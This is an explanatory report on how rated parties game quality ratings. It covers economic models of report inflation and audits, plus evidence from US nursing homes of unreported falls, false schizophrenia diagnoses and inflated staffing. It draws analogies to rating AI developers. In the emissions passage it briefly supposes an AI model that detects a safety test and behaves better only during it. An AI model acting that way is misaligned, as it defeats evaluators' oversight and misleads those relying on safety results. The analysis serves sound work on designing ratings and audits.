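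A rater who studied reports from before the rating existed would find that the reports matched quality exactly and would give them a weight of 1. Once the rated parties respond to the rating, it is no more accurate than giving everyone the average.

The rater could then refit the weight to the new reports. In this example, if the current weight is b, the refitted weight is 1/(1 + b²). Starting from 1, the weight moves to 0.50, then to 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settles at about 0.68. Further refitting doesn't change it, because 0.68 is the best weight for the reports that parties submit when the weight is 0.68.

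Even so, the total error is lowest at a weight of 0.59, not 0.68. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely worsens the fit to existing reports, and it gives the parties less reason to inflate future ones.

A rater who sets the weight at 0.59 would want to raise it to 0.74 after seeing the reports, because reports submitted under the lower weight are relatively honest. Raising it would reduce the error on those reports from 0.29 to 0.26, but the parties would then inflate more, and the error would rise to 0.37. The rater therefore has to commit in advance to leaving some of the information in the reports unused, and the parties have to believe that commitment.

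Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that underused credit data would be at a disadvantage against competing banks. Organisations that rate AI developers could face similar competitive pressure, since a rater that discounted developers' reports might look less accurate than its rivals until the developers adjusted their reporting.

The damage in this model comes from differences in gaming ability. If every home inflated its report by the same amount, the rater could subtract that amount without losing information. But suppose one home's quality is 1.00 above average and its gaming ability is average, while another's quality is only 0.32 above average but its gaming ability is 1 above average. At a weight of 0.68, both reports come to 1.00 after the rater subtracts average gaming. Inflation puts homes in the wrong order only if some inflate more than others, so proof that nursing homes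 inflate their reports on average would not show that the stars rank them wrongly.

The model implies that a rating becomes less accurate as more customers and money depend on it. If the parties care twice as much about the rating, the gaming part of the error becomes 4b⁴. Refitting then settles at a weight of 0.50, with an error of 0.50. The best weight, about 0.42, still leaves an error of 0.46.

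The size of the error depends on whether the parties that are better at gaming also offer better quality. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. In nursing homes the correlation could instead be positive, if well-managed homes provide better care and also fill in forms more skilfully, and this would reduce the error. The rater might also want to measure g itself, as a sign of competent management. In the worked example, once g makes up more than about 38 percent of what the rater wants to measure, the rater should give the report more weight than refitting would.

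The model also treats everything a party adds to its report as gaming. In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) instead let people's changes to the measured features alter their real outcomes. A rater then has to decide whether to predict outcomes accurately or improve them, because the two goals can require different weights. This matters for nursing homes, where some measures improved after public reporting because care improved. Putting less weight on falls would reduce the incentive to misreport them, but also the incentive to prevent them.

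### Several inputs and one published score

If a rater underweights a home's self-reported figures, families who can see those figures can restore the weight themselves. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) examined this problem with several inputs, an intermediary that combines them into a score, and a reader who makes a decision.

The best score gives some inputs less weight than would be justified once the reports are in, and others more, so that it is still right on average. Ball found that an input should be underweighted more when parties differ widely in their ability to distort it and, more surprisingly, when it is a very accurate sign of quality. An accurate input still gets more weight than a poor one, but the larger weight gives parties more reason to distort it.

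Ball showed that publishing only the composite score usually leads to more accurate decisions than publishing every input. A reader who sees only the score knows that some inputs have the "wrong" weights but cannot separate the inputs to correct the weights.

However, the benefit of hiding the inputs can be very small. In Ball's numerical example, two inputs are equally accurate, but the ability to distort the second varies twice as much. Without gaming, each would get a weight of one third. If the rater kept those weights despite gaming, Ball's formulas imply an error of about 0.395. Readers who saw both inputs and adjusted for gaming would settle on weights of about 0.34 and 0.28, with an error of 0.377. Hiding the inputs behind the best composite, with weights of 0.35 and 0.27, would lower the error only to 0.376. Nearly all the improvement comes from allowing for the second input's weakness.

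Secrecy also has drawbacks that Ball's model leaves out. The model assumes that the reader wants to predict a single quality, but one buyer of an AI model may worry about privacy and another about cyberattacks. Given only a composite score, neither could reweight it to suit their needs, and outside researchers could not check it.

The advice about weights is easier to apply. CMS already follows it in part by giving priority to inspections, the evidence homes find hardest to alter. Ball cites some practical support for designing a rule around manipulation, a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues (2023) in which such a rule outperformed one that ignored manipulation.

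### What cut points do

Suppose a home needs 60 points for its next star, each extra point takes one unit of effort, and the star is worth five units of effort to the home. A home at 57 gains by raising its score to 60, since that takes only three units. A home at 54 would need six, so it doesn't try, and a home at 75 already has the star. As a result, fewer homes score between 55 and 59, and more score exactly 60. Better care and better paperwork would both produce this pattern, so it shows that homes are responding to the rating but not how.

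If 60 is also the true standard of acceptable care, the rater can do better by setting the cut point higher. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), a computer science paper on pass-or-fail decisions, makes the same kind of assumption about effort and concludes that a rater facing gaming should never set a threshold easier than the true one. With the cut point at 65, homes between 60 and 64 raise their scores to 65 and pass. A home at 59 would need six units of effort for a star worth five, so it doesn't try. As a result, exactly the acceptable homes pass.

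Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, proved that the best test in their model works this way, with a pass mark above the real standard and acceptable parties falsifying their results to reach it. They call this "productive falsification" because it helps the test separate good parties from bad ones. It is an uncomfortable thing to recommend to a safety rater, because an acceptable home at 60 has to spend five units of effort to prove that it is acceptable, and a scrupulous one that refused to inflate its score would fail. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), a later study of related rules, notes that rules which give nobody a reason to falsify avoid this burden and put parties on an equal footing.

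The rater also needs room to raise the pass mark. If the highest possible score were 62, a home at 58 could reach it with four units of effort and still gain one unit overall. Perez-Richet and Skreta would give that home a one-in-five chance of passing as it is, which is worth the same one unit and removes its reason to cheat. Few regulators could defend a lottery that sometimes passed substandard nursing homes.

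Whether the cut points stay fixed matters more over several years. If five homes with scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 each gain 20 points, the number with top marks under a fixed cut point of 80 rises from two to four. Under a curve that gives top marks only to the two best homes, the same two keep them.

Fixed cut points let ratings drift upward, whether homes improve their care or only their paperwork. If the scale has a maximum, ratings eventually bunch at the top, and Frankel and Kartik note that this can destroy information even when every party is equally good at gaming. A rater can raise the cut points periodically, as CMS has done, but some homes then lose stars even though their care hasn't changed.

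A curve removes inflation that all homes share, as the constant does in Frankel and Kartik's model. It also hides any improvement or decline that all homes share. Homes still have an incentive to inflate their scores, because a home that inflates more than the others moves up and one that stops while others continue falls behind. A curve does make it harder to aim just above a cut point, because a home cannot be sure where the cut point will be.

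### When false reporting pays

Perez-Richet and Skreta count expected fines among the costs of falsification, which means that a rater can raise those costs through audits. Let G be what a party gains from an inflated rating, p the chance that an audit exposes it, and L everything the party loses if that happens, including the gain itself. Compared with honest reporting, inflating brings in G and costs p·L on average. It therefore pays when:

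G > p·L

Suppose a home would earn an extra $100,000 from a higher rating. Auditors check one home in ten and detect a false report in half of those checks, so the chance of detection, p, is 5 percent. If exposure would cost the home $1 million, its expected loss from inflating its rating is $50,000, which is less than the gain. To deter it, the rater would have to raise the chance of detection to at least 10 percent or the loss to at least $2 million.

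If the only penalty is a corrected rating, the party loses only what it gained, so L equals G. Inflating the rating then pays whenever the chance of detection is below 100 percent. Correction helps readers, but it doesn't deter a party that cares only about money.

Auditors can also punish an honest home by mistake. If they would do so with probability e, a home gains from inflating when G is greater than (p − e)·L. Harsh penalties for entries that depend on a nurse's judgment may therefore deter less than they seem to. An auditor may also find a false report and keep quiet about it, especially if the audited party pays the auditor. Researchers studied this problem in a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat.

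The calculation assumes that parties compare average gains and losses. A cautious owner might stay honest even if the risk of exposure were lower than the calculation requires, while a home close to bankruptcy might ignore a fine it could never pay. If an audit of an AI model takes longer than the model stays on sale, the developer has already collected most of the gain, so the penalty has to fall on the company or its later models.

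In an earlier version of their paper, Skreta and Perez-Richet (2021) considered a population with just two types, acceptable and unacceptable, in which a user with no test would reject everyone. If faking a good result is free and nobody can detect it, the test gives the user no useful information. If faking costs 30 percent of what a pass is worth, the most useful test rejects all the unacceptable parties but passes only 30 percent of the acceptable ones, because a higher pass rate would make faking worthwhile. If audits raised the cost of faking to the full value of a pass, the test could pass every acceptable party.

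The 2022 version adds that detecting falsification is most valuable where falsification is easy. When readers can see how far a party has falsified its results, they can discount those results, and the party gains less by falsifying further. This seems relevant to company grades based on published policies, since writing a good policy is far easier than following it.

Perez-Richet and Skreta's main practical example is vehicle emissions. Manufacturers do most of the testing at their own facilities, and the US Environmental Protection Agency audits their data and retests some of the vehicles. Some manufacturers still installed software that detected test conditions and reduced emissions only during tests. An audit of their paperwork would have found the reported figures accurate. Similarly, checking a developer's records would not expose an AI model that detected a safety test and behaved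 better during it.

### Predictions that nursing home records can test

The direction of the effects is easier to test than the weights of 0.59 and 0.68, because those weights depend on variances chosen for the example and nobody can observe a nursing home's gaming ability directly. Frankel and Kartik describe their model as deliberately stylised and meant to make a qualitative point.

| Prediction | Evidence that bears on it | Another explanation to rule out |
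|---|---|---|
| Care that earns no stars suffers | Trends in outcomes that CMS tracks but does not rate | Homes admit sicker residents |
| Some homes inflate more than others | Each home's reports compared with Medicare claims | Careless record-keeping |
| Reports become less accurate as stakes rise | The same comparison before and after a measure counts toward the stars | Changes in how CMS defines the measure |
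| Scores pile up just above cut points | The spread of scores on either side | Real improvement by homes near the cut point |
| Ratings drift upward under fixed cut points | Star ratings compared with independent outcomes over time | Better care across the industry |
| Audits reduce false reports if the expected loss is large enough | Reports before and after CMS starts checking them | Homes change their care at the same time |

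The models also assume that parties understand the scoring rule and respond to it fully. Large nursing home chains can afford staff or consultants to do this, but a small independent home may not, and this uneven response would make the ratings less accurate. The rater in Frankel and Kartik's model must also know how much gaming ability varies. CMS could try to estimate this from more than 14,000 homes. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, too few for a reliable estimate, and has no equivalent of Medicare claims to compare with the companies' reports.

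## Nursing homes' own reports checked against hospital and pharmacy records

When a nursing home resident breaks a hip in a fall and goes to hospital, the injury should appear in two separate records. The hospital bills Medicare using codes for the injury and its cause. The home completes a discharge assessment for the MDS, which includes the number of falls with major injury since the previous assessment. Researchers can match the two records to see whether the home reported the fall.

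Earlier government reviews relied heavily on nursing homes' own reports in the MDS and compared them with medical records, so they missed events that a home had never reported. Researchers can find those events by starting from hospital bills instead. Hospitals also have no stake in a nursing home's star rating.

### Falls missing from the assessments

The most recent national check comes from the Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG), which audits CMS programmes. For HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), analysts worked in three steps:

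1. They searched hospital bills from July 2022 to June 2023 for admissions after a fall, and kept those with a major injury as CMS defines it, such as a broken bone, a dislocated joint or bleeding around the brain.
2. They matched each patient to a nursing home discharge assessment dated within a day of the admission, which showed that the person had been living in the home.
3. They checked whether that assessment recorded at least one fall with major injury.

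Nursing homes had left out 18,369 of the 42,236 falls found, or 43 percent. They had time to get these entries right, because they have 14 days after a resident leaves to complete the assessment, and CMS expects them to correct it if they later learn of a fall or find that an injury was worse than they thought.

The 43 percent figure includes short-stay residents, but the falls measure used in the star rating covers only long-stay residents, who have been in the home for more than 100 days. Homes left out 27 percent of long-stay residents' falls, half the rate for short-stay residents.

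| Group | Share of falls not reported |
|---|---|
| Long-stay residents | 27% |
| Short-stay residents | 54% |
| Government homes | 33% |
| Non-profit homes | 39% |
| For-profit homes | 45% |
| Rural homes | 31% |
| Other homes | 48% |
| Homes with one star overall | 43% |
| Homes with five stars overall | 45% |
| Homes with the highest published fall rates (5% or more) | about one third |
| Homes with the lowest published fall rates (0–2%) | almost two thirds |

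The findings in the last two rows undermine the published figures most. Suppose two homes each have 100 long-stay residents. In the first, three residents have a serious fall, and the home reports all three. In the second, six do, and the home reports two. Care Compare would show 3 percent for the first home and 2 percent for the second, so a family comparing them would pick the home where twice as many residents had a serious fall.

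HHS OIG's conclusion that low published rates probably result from unreported falls, rather than few falls, goes a little too far. Leaving out falls lowers a home's published rate, so homes that leave out many tend to end up in the lowest group. But homes with no serious falls are also missing from the calculation, since they had nothing to report. According to HHS OIG's presentation of the findings, *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026), about 17 percent of homes had none that year. Some homes with low rates are safe, but families have no way to tell which ones.

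Five-star and one-star homes left out almost the same share of falls, so the overall star rating doesn't help identify homes that underreport. One five-star home in New York had 13 serious falls and reported three. Its published fall rate was 1.3 percent, well below the national average of 3.4 percent. Star ratings do seem to be related to how many falls occur. The inspector general's companion study found more falls in homes with lower ratings, according to AGG's *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*, a law firm's summary.

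Nobody can calculate the correct published rates from these data, because the published measure also covers stays that Medicare didn't pay for and falls that never led to a hospital admission, such as a broken wrist treated in an emergency department. Homes may report those falls better or worse than the ones in the study. The search of hospital bills also misses falls when hospitals leave out the code. Records from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older people use instead of traditional Medicare, are often incomplete. Missing bills make the count of falls too low, but they change the unreported share only if homes report those falls at a different rate.

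### Carelessness or concealment

HHS OIG did not investigate why homes left out falls, and hospital bills cannot show intent. For-profit homes omitted more falls than government homes, as one would expect if money were the motive. However, homes omitted falls among short-stay residents twice as often as falls among long-stay residents. If homes were hiding falls only to protect their star ratings, one would expect the opposite, because only long-stay residents' falls count toward the rating.

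Plain carelessness could explain this. Staff know recent arrivals less well and may not see them again after the hospital stay. Under-reporting also happens outside nursing homes. In an earlier study, the inspector general found that agencies providing care in people's own homes had not accurately reported 55 percent of serious falls.

The motive doesn't matter to a family reading the published rate, but it affects the remedy. Training may help careless staff, but it will do little about a home that leaves out falls deliberately. Adding hospital claims to the measure could address both problems, depending on how CMS does it. A panel of experts advising the agency split evenly between two designs. One would use claims only to correct the severity of falls that homes had already reported, so it would miss falls that homes never reported. The other would also count falls that appear only in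 the claims. The specifications CMS released in November 2025 use both homes' reports and hospital claims to identify falls, according to the HHS OIG presentation.

### Better quality stars for homes that reported less

Researchers have also compared homes that report most of their falls with homes that report few. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023) examined severe pressure ulcers and falls with major injury at 13,179 homes from 2011 to 2017. Severe pressure ulcers are wounds through the full thickness of the skin, sometimes down to muscle or bone. The study counted a case only if the resident returned to the same home within a day of leaving hospital, which made it more likely that the home knew what had happened.

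Homes had reported 60.0 percent of 98,669 falls and 67.7 percent of 39,894 pressure ulcers. All of these cases involved long-stay residents, so the inspector general's figure to compare with the 40 percent of falls that went unreported is 27 percent, not 43 percent. Reporting may have improved between the two periods, but the studies also differ in that Sanghavi and Chen used only traditional Medicare data and defined long stays differently.

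They then grouped the homes by the share of cases each home reported. The table compares homes that reported less than half of their cases with homes that reported more than about 80 percent. For ulcers, it includes only homes with at least three cases.

| Average per home | Few falls reported | Most falls reported | Few ulcers reported | Most ulcers reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases reported | 33.0% | 94.3% | 34.2% | 94.5% |
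| Hospital admissions per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Published rate for the measure | 2.63% | 3.71% | 6.25% | 8.23% |
| Quality-measure stars | 3.69 | 3.52 | 3.57 | 3.41 |
| Inspection stars | 2.69 | 2.84 | 2.58 | 2.48 |
| Staffing stars | 2.98 | 3.21 | 2.85 | 2.87 |
| Overall stars | 3.08 | 3.22 | 2.90 | 2.77 |

The two groups of homes in the falls columns sent residents to hospital after falls at nearly the same rate. But the homes that reported little recorded only about 0.4 of these falls per 100 residents, compared with about 1.2 in the other group, so their published fall rate was lower. They also had more stars for quality, despite worse ratings from inspectors and fewer stars for staffing.

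Homes that reported little had an average advantage of 0.17 quality stars, equivalent to about one home in six gaining a star. Falls are only one of many quality measures, so a large effect would be surprising. These homes still had lower overall ratings, because their weaker inspection and staffing stars outweighed the gain. An individual home could still have gained, particularly if the extra quality points took it to five stars.

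Homes that reported few pressure ulcers had better quality stars, but they also had better inspection stars and a third fewer hospital admissions for ulcers, so some of their advantage was probably real. Frankel and Kartik's model leaves open whether the parties that distort their reports most also offer worse quality. The homes that distort most seem to offer worse quality in the case of falls but not ulcers, so a rater couldn't correct both measures with one assumption about which homes exaggerate.

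In that model, only uneven inflation puts homes in the wrong order, and reporting here was very uneven, with 3,928 homes reporting a third of their falls on average and 3,813 reporting nearly all of them. Some of this spread is chance, because the average home with any such falls had only about eight in seven years. If every home reported each fall with the same 60 percent probability, a home with eight falls would report fewer than half of them about 17 percent of the time and more than 80 percent of them about 11 percent of the time. Sanghavi and Chen found 31 percent of homes in the lower group and 30 percent in the higher one. Homes with fewer than eight falls would vary more, but differences between states suggest that chance doesn't explain all of the spread. In the inspector general's data, the unreported share for a whole state's homes ranged from 21 percent in South Dakota to 61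 percent in California.

### Why dishonest homes are hard to pick out

Sanghavi and Chen found that in states where nursing homes reported a larger share of their falls, they tended to report a smaller share of their ulcers. Each additional percentage point of falls reported was associated with 0.42 percentage points fewer ulcers reported. This is the reverse of what we would expect if some homes were simply dishonest, because those homes should hide both. Privacy rules limited what the researchers could publish about single homes, but they say that most of their patterns held at that level too.

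Their explanation begins with racial segregation among nursing homes. White residents went to hospital for serious falls more than twice as often as Black residents in the same kind of home, while Black residents went for severe ulcers about twice as often as White residents. Homes also reported an event more accurately when it happened to their residents more often. A home with mostly White residents therefore has many falls and reports them fairly well, but has few severe ulcers and reports them poorly. The difference seems to come more from practice at reporting an event than from honesty. Homes that reported most of their falls also had more registered nurse hours, which again suggests that a home's capacity to report plays a part.

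An agency that used missing falls to identify dishonest homes would therefore clear many homes that leave out ulcers, and would more often flag homes with many Black residents. It would also have very few falls by which to judge most homes. According to the HHS OIG presentation, 69 percent of homes had between zero and three serious falls in a year. If a home with three falls had the national average chance of reporting each one, it would report none of them about 8 percent of the time. Using several years of data would provide more cases, but the home may change owners or staff in that time.

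Billing records show that nursing homes sometimes left pressure ulcers off residents' assessments even though someone at the home knew about them. In *Accuracy of Pressure Ulcer Events in US Nursing Home Ratings*, Chen, Gleason and Sanghavi (2022) examined 42,467 bills that nursing homes had sent to Medicare for short-stay residents with a pressure ulcer among the leading diagnoses. In 7.3 percent of these cases, roughly 3,100, the home had listed the ulcer on its bill but on none of the resident's assessments during the stay. This doesn't prove concealment, because billing staff and the nurses who complete assessments may not compare their records.

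Chen and colleagues also tested whether homes with fewer severe ulcers had more stars. In 2014, the fifth of homes with the lowest rates had 0.4 hospital admissions for ulcers per 100 residents, and the fifth with the highest rates had 3.2. Yet 75.8 percent of the first group and 65.7 percent of the second had four or five quality stars. The correlation between a home's admission rate and its quality stars was −0.029, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship. By 2017 it had strengthened only to −0.092.

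In 2014, even the published ulcer measures tracked hospital admissions poorly, with correlations of 0.319 for long-stay residents and 0.040 for short-stay residents. Readers would have learned little more from them than from the star ratings, which combine many measures and need not follow any one of them closely.

### Gaming through an exclusion rule

A home can also improve a rate without hiding the event itself, by changing which residents are counted. Antipsychotic drugs can sedate people, and they raise the risk of death in older patients with dementia, so CMS tracks how many long-stay residents receive them. It began publishing the figure in 2012 and added it to the star ratings in 2015. The measure excludes residents with schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome or Huntington's disease.

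Suppose a home gives antipsychotics to 20 of its 100 residents, a rate of 20 percent, and no resident has a condition that CMS excludes from the calculation. If staff then record schizophrenia for 15 of the 20, CMS removes those 15 and the rate falls to 5 out of 85, or about 6 percent, although every resident still takes the same drugs. Not reporting the drugs could have a similar effect, but a pharmacy's bill could reveal that directly, whereas a diagnosis is a matter of judgment.

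Chen and Grabowski (2023), in *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*, checked homes' reports of both antipsychotic use and qualifying diagnoses against claims. They used a random 20 percent sample of Medicare members aged 65 and over, which included 238,778 long-stay residents in 2018 and 2019, and compared each resident's records quarter by quarter. When pharmacy claims showed an antipsychotic, the home had reported it 87.8 percent of the time. But when the home reported schizophrenia, only 54.8 percent of the entries had a matching diagnosis in the resident's medical claims from the previous year. The match rates for two rarer conditions, Tourette's and Huntington's, were 46.5 percent and 72.4 percent.

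Homes were therefore much more accurate about the drugs than about the diagnoses that excuse them. One would expect this pattern if homes chose the safer way to lower their rate, but Chen and Grabowski also suggest that some homes' electronic records may fill in the drug entry automatically.

Of the antipsychotic use that appeared in both sets of records, 16.2 percent involved an excluded condition that only the nursing home had reported. CMS counted about 63 percent of this drug use under the old rules. It would have counted about 79 percent, roughly a quarter more, if it had required a matching claim.

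A diagnosis can be correct even if no claim supports it, because someone diagnosed with schizophrenia decades ago may now see doctors mostly about other illnesses. The share of diagnoses without a supporting claim also depends on how far back researchers look. For *CMS Could Improve the Data It Uses To Monitor Antipsychotic Drugs*, HHS OIG checked two years of claims for residents reported to have schizophrenia in 2018 and found no support for the diagnosis for nearly one third of the residents. Chen and Grabowski looked back one year and found no support for 45 percent of entries. They counted residents once per quarter, which may also explain some of the difference.

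People in the industry blame paperwork for some of the gap. A pharmacy executive told McKnight's Long-Term Care News that residents often arrive with incomplete documentation, though he conceded that homes focused on their quality measures may have overused schizophrenia codes. Chen and Grabowski mention another innocent explanation, that a national campaign against unnecessary antipsychotics may have led homes to assess residents with dementia more closely and better document the reasons for their drugs.

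These explanations do not fit the timing well. ECRI's *OIG* (2022), a summary of another report by the inspector general, says that unsupported schizophrenia diagnoses rose by 194 percent between 2015, the year the antipsychotic measure entered the stars, and 2019. The number of residents with such diagnoses grew from about 6,400 to 19,000, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Remaining ‘High and Unchanged’ For A Decade, OIG Report Slams Nursing Home* (2022). Poor admission paperwork is a long-standing problem, so it would not by itself cause a sudden rise. Doctors also usually diagnose schizophrenia in people in their late teens or early twenties, so a wave of new cases in nursing homes would be odd. Still, the rise is hard to attribute to the rating alone, because the rating covers the whole country, leaving no unrated homes for comparison, and the campaign against antipsychotics was under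 way in the same years.

The weakness is that the rated party decides which cases count. An AI safety rating would have the same weakness if developers could discard failed tests as invalid without showing the rater why.

### What staff told inspectors

There is direct evidence of intent at some homes. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) draws on 40 CMS inspections from 2018 to 2021, in which inspectors read records and interviewed staff, residents and families. A nurse at one home said staff routinely added schizophrenia diagnoses "to help our quality measures". A director of nursing at another called it a bad practice but said "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures".

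At one home, staff started adding the diagnosis after noticing how many residents took antipsychotics. Within a few years, the home's reported rate of antipsychotic use fell from more than 80 percent to 5 percent. Some homes set up alerts in their electronic records to find residents who took the drugs without the diagnosis, and at one home a nurse practitioner added it to dozens of records in a single day. Others changed assessments they had already sent to CMS. CMS lets homes correct errors, and these homes said they were fixing data entry errors, but inspectors found that they had replaced accurate information with false information.

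Sometimes the instructions came from the company that owned the home. Staff at two homes said company officials had given them a list of more than 200 conditions, including epilepsy, alcoholism and coma, to treat as part of a "schizophrenia umbrella". At another home, staff who objected said their director of nursing refused to sign off on assessments until they added the diagnosis. The list supports the idea that large chains are better equipped to game a rating, because one official can teach the method to staff at many homes at once.

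Homes had other motives besides their star ratings. Some medical directors used the diagnosis to satisfy pharmacists, who must review each resident's drugs every month, or to avoid a citation from inspectors. One diagnosed a 77-year-old without seeing the resident. A home that didn't care about its rating could have had the same reasons to invent the diagnosis, so removing the measure from the star ratings wouldn't end the practice.

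Residents got worse care because of false diagnoses. Some with dementia did not get treatment suited to it, and one 85-year-old had a schizophrenia diagnosis although nobody had done the laboratory tests to rule out an acute illness. Families often didn't know about the new diagnosis. Like false reports about falls, a false diagnosis can mislead people choosing a home, but it can also mislead the resident's next doctor.

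These 40 cases don't show how common the practice is. CMS supplied 78 reports of inspections that already focused on dementia care or schizophrenia, and HHS OIG chose among them partly by looking for citations over antipsychotics and false diagnoses. HHS OIG did not independently check the inspectors' accounts. HealthDay's *Nursing Homes Accused of False Diagnoses to Hide Drug Use* reports that the industry association AHCA called the homes a "very small subset" that did not reflect national trends. That is a fair objection to any national estimate, but it doesn't refute the accounts of staff who described what they had done and why.

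CMS replied that its own inspectors had found these cases and that it had already dealt with them. It also cited its schizophrenia audits and the new claims-based antipsychotic measure.

Checking claims will not catch every false diagnosis. If a doctor records schizophrenia without grounds and then bills Medicare for treating it, the bill will appear to confirm the home's report. Some of the 54.8 percent of diagnoses that Chen and Grabowski could match may therefore be false too. HHS OIG recommended that CMS also watch for homes that report many new diagnoses or often change old assessments, and look for similar patterns among homes with the same owner. CMS said it had already carried out the recommendation and asked to close it, but HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* page still lists it as open.

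## Signs of inflation in profits, complaints and staffing rosters

An auditor can check a resident's reported fall against a hospital bill, but no outside record shows how many stars a home deserves. Researchers who suspect that whole ratings are inflated therefore have to test for it indirectly. They predict the pattern that honest improvement would produce in data that homes do not control, such as inspections and complaints, and then look for it.

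Han and colleagues did this for their 1,219 California homes over the rating's first five years, combining CMS's ratings with the homes' financial accounts and complaints collected by the state. Self-reported ratings rose quickly. The share of homes with five quality stars went from 11 to 33 percent, according to Brookings' *Misleading scores detected in the federal nursing home rating system*, a commentary on the study. The contrast with inspection stars, which barely moved, is weak evidence because CMS's curve keeps the share of homes at each inspection level nearly constant.

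### Inspection stars, profits and complaints

If staffing and quality stars reflect good care, inspectors should tend to rate the same homes well. Han and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.2 between inspection stars and each of these self-reported ratings in the same year. The correlation between self-reported stars and the next year's inspection stars was −0.094.

Low correlations could also arise because the ratings measure different things. Inspectors cite homes for expired food and badly stored medicines, which have little to do with pressure ulcers. The correlation between the two self-reported ratings was also only about 0.2. It would probably be higher if many homes were exaggerating both, so this test is weak evidence of inflation.

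Han and colleagues also asked whether homes with more money at stake gained more stars from their own reports. They calculated the average daily profit per resident at each overall rating. They defined a home's profit at stake as the difference between the average at its inspection rating and the average at the highest overall rating it could reach.

| Inspection stars | Average profit per resident per day at that overall rating | Highest overall rating within reach | Profit at stake | Average gain if self-reported stars were random |
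|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.52 | 2 | $0.72 | 0.44 stars |
| 2 | $9.23 | 4 | $4.01 | 0.50 stars |
| 3 | $10.44 | 5 | $6.44 | 0.50 stars |
| 4 | $13.25 | 5 | $3.63 | 0.44 stars |
| 5 | $16.88 | 5 | $0 | 0 stars |

Homes with more at stake gained more stars. However, the rating's rules would produce such a link even if no home responded to financial incentives. The last column, which is not from the study, assumes that every home has a 25 percent chance of five stars in each self-reported domain and no chance of one star. Under these assumptions, homes with two or three inspection stars still gain the most, because they have the most room to rise. Stronger incentives would also encourage real improvement, since a home can earn a staffing star by hiring nurses.

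The profit figures suggest that a full California home of average size (87 residents) with three inspection stars could gain about $204,000 a year from a false report, or $6.44 per resident per day. If the chance of exposure were 5 percent, misreporting would pay unless exposure cost the home more than $4 million. The true gain is probably smaller, because homes with better ratings may be more profitable for other reasons.

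Complaints are a better test because they come from residents, families and others outside the home's management. If overall ratings measured quality, homes with the same overall rating should have similar numbers of complaints, whatever their inspection rating.

| Average complaints | 1 star overall | 2 overall | 3 overall | 4 overall | 5 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 inspection star | 7.98 | 6.99 | – | – | – |
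| 2 inspection stars | 6.19 | 6.27 | 6.01 | 8.39 | – |
| 3 inspection stars | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.63 | 4.94 | 4.06 |
| 4 inspection stars | – | 3.92 | 3.80 | 3.50 | 2.83 |
| 5 inspection stars | – | – | 6.67 | 2.16 | 2.42 |

Among homes with four stars overall, those with two inspection stars had almost four times as many complaints as those with five. Families would have seen the same four stars for both. Within most rows, by contrast, the overall rating made no significant difference. Homes with three inspection stars averaged 4.63 complaints if they stayed at three overall and 4.06 if their own reports lifted them to five. (The 6.67 in the bottom row comes from only four cases.)

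The pattern fits inflation, but the rating system creates part of it. CMS counts violations found in complaint investigations toward the inspection stars, and the state's data include those complaints. A home with many justified complaints would tend to have fewer inspection stars even without inflation.

Some of the extra stars also seem deserved. Homes that rose from four inspection stars to five overall had significantly fewer complaints than four-star homes that did not rise. Across all homes, those with the lowest self-reported ratings averaged 6.07 complaints, compared with 3.09 for those with five stars in both self-reported domains. The self-reports contained some information about quality, though less than their effect on the overall rating implied.

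### How Han and colleagues reached 6 percent

To estimate how many homes inflated their ratings, Han and colleagues used one record per home per year and worked in four steps:

1. They classed a record as honest if the home's own reports had not raised its rating and it had fewer complaints than the median for homes with similar self-reported stars. This gave 1,345 honest records and 3,033 suspect ones.
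2. Using only the honest records, they fitted a model that predicts overall stars from size, ownership, local competition, profit at stake and a few other characteristics.
3. They calculated the highest rating the model would allow each suspect record, using the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for each characteristic's effect.
4. They flagged every suspect record whose actual rating was higher still.

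The model flagged 184 records, or 6.07 percent of the suspects. A looser 90 percent interval raised the count to 379, or 12.5 percent. The journal version, *Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018), gives a range of 6 to 8.5 percent.

NIHCM, a foundation that funded the research, summarised the result as showing that at least 6 percent of nursing homes inflated their reports. But the 6 percent is the share of suspect records that were flagged, and flagged records make up only 4.2 percent of all records. Nor is the figure a minimum. The model was trained only on homes whose reports had not raised their ratings, so it could flag an excellent home that had earned two extra stars. The confidence intervals also account for uncertainty about average effects but not for ordinary differences between homes. On the other hand, a home that lied only to avoid losing a star could be classed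 as honest.

The flags are more useful for deciding which homes to audit. Large homes, for-profit homes and homes with more profit at stake were more likely to be flagged, and homes with a council of residents' families were less likely. The method may partly explain the result for size, because a small home has fewer people to complain and so is more easily classed as honest. CMS could test the flags by auditing some flagged homes and a random sample of others, then comparing how many false reports it finds in each group.

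An estimate of 6 percent is consistent with the inspector general's finding that homes left out 43 percent of serious falls, because the estimate is about ratings, not falls. If each of 100 homes had ten serious falls and left out four, 40 percent of the falls would be missing, but no home would stand out. Missing falls also rarely change a home's overall rating, because they affect only one of its many quality measures.

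### What payroll records revealed about staffing

Researchers could check staffing claims directly against payroll records. Homes used to report their staffing for the two weeks before an inspection, according to California Healthline, and CMS began using daily payroll data for the stars in April 2018. Both kinds of record existed for the same homes for a time, and Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski compared them in a 2019 study of 15,399 homes. McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* reported that 70 percent had claimed more care staff than their payroll records supported, and the gap was widest at for-profit homes.

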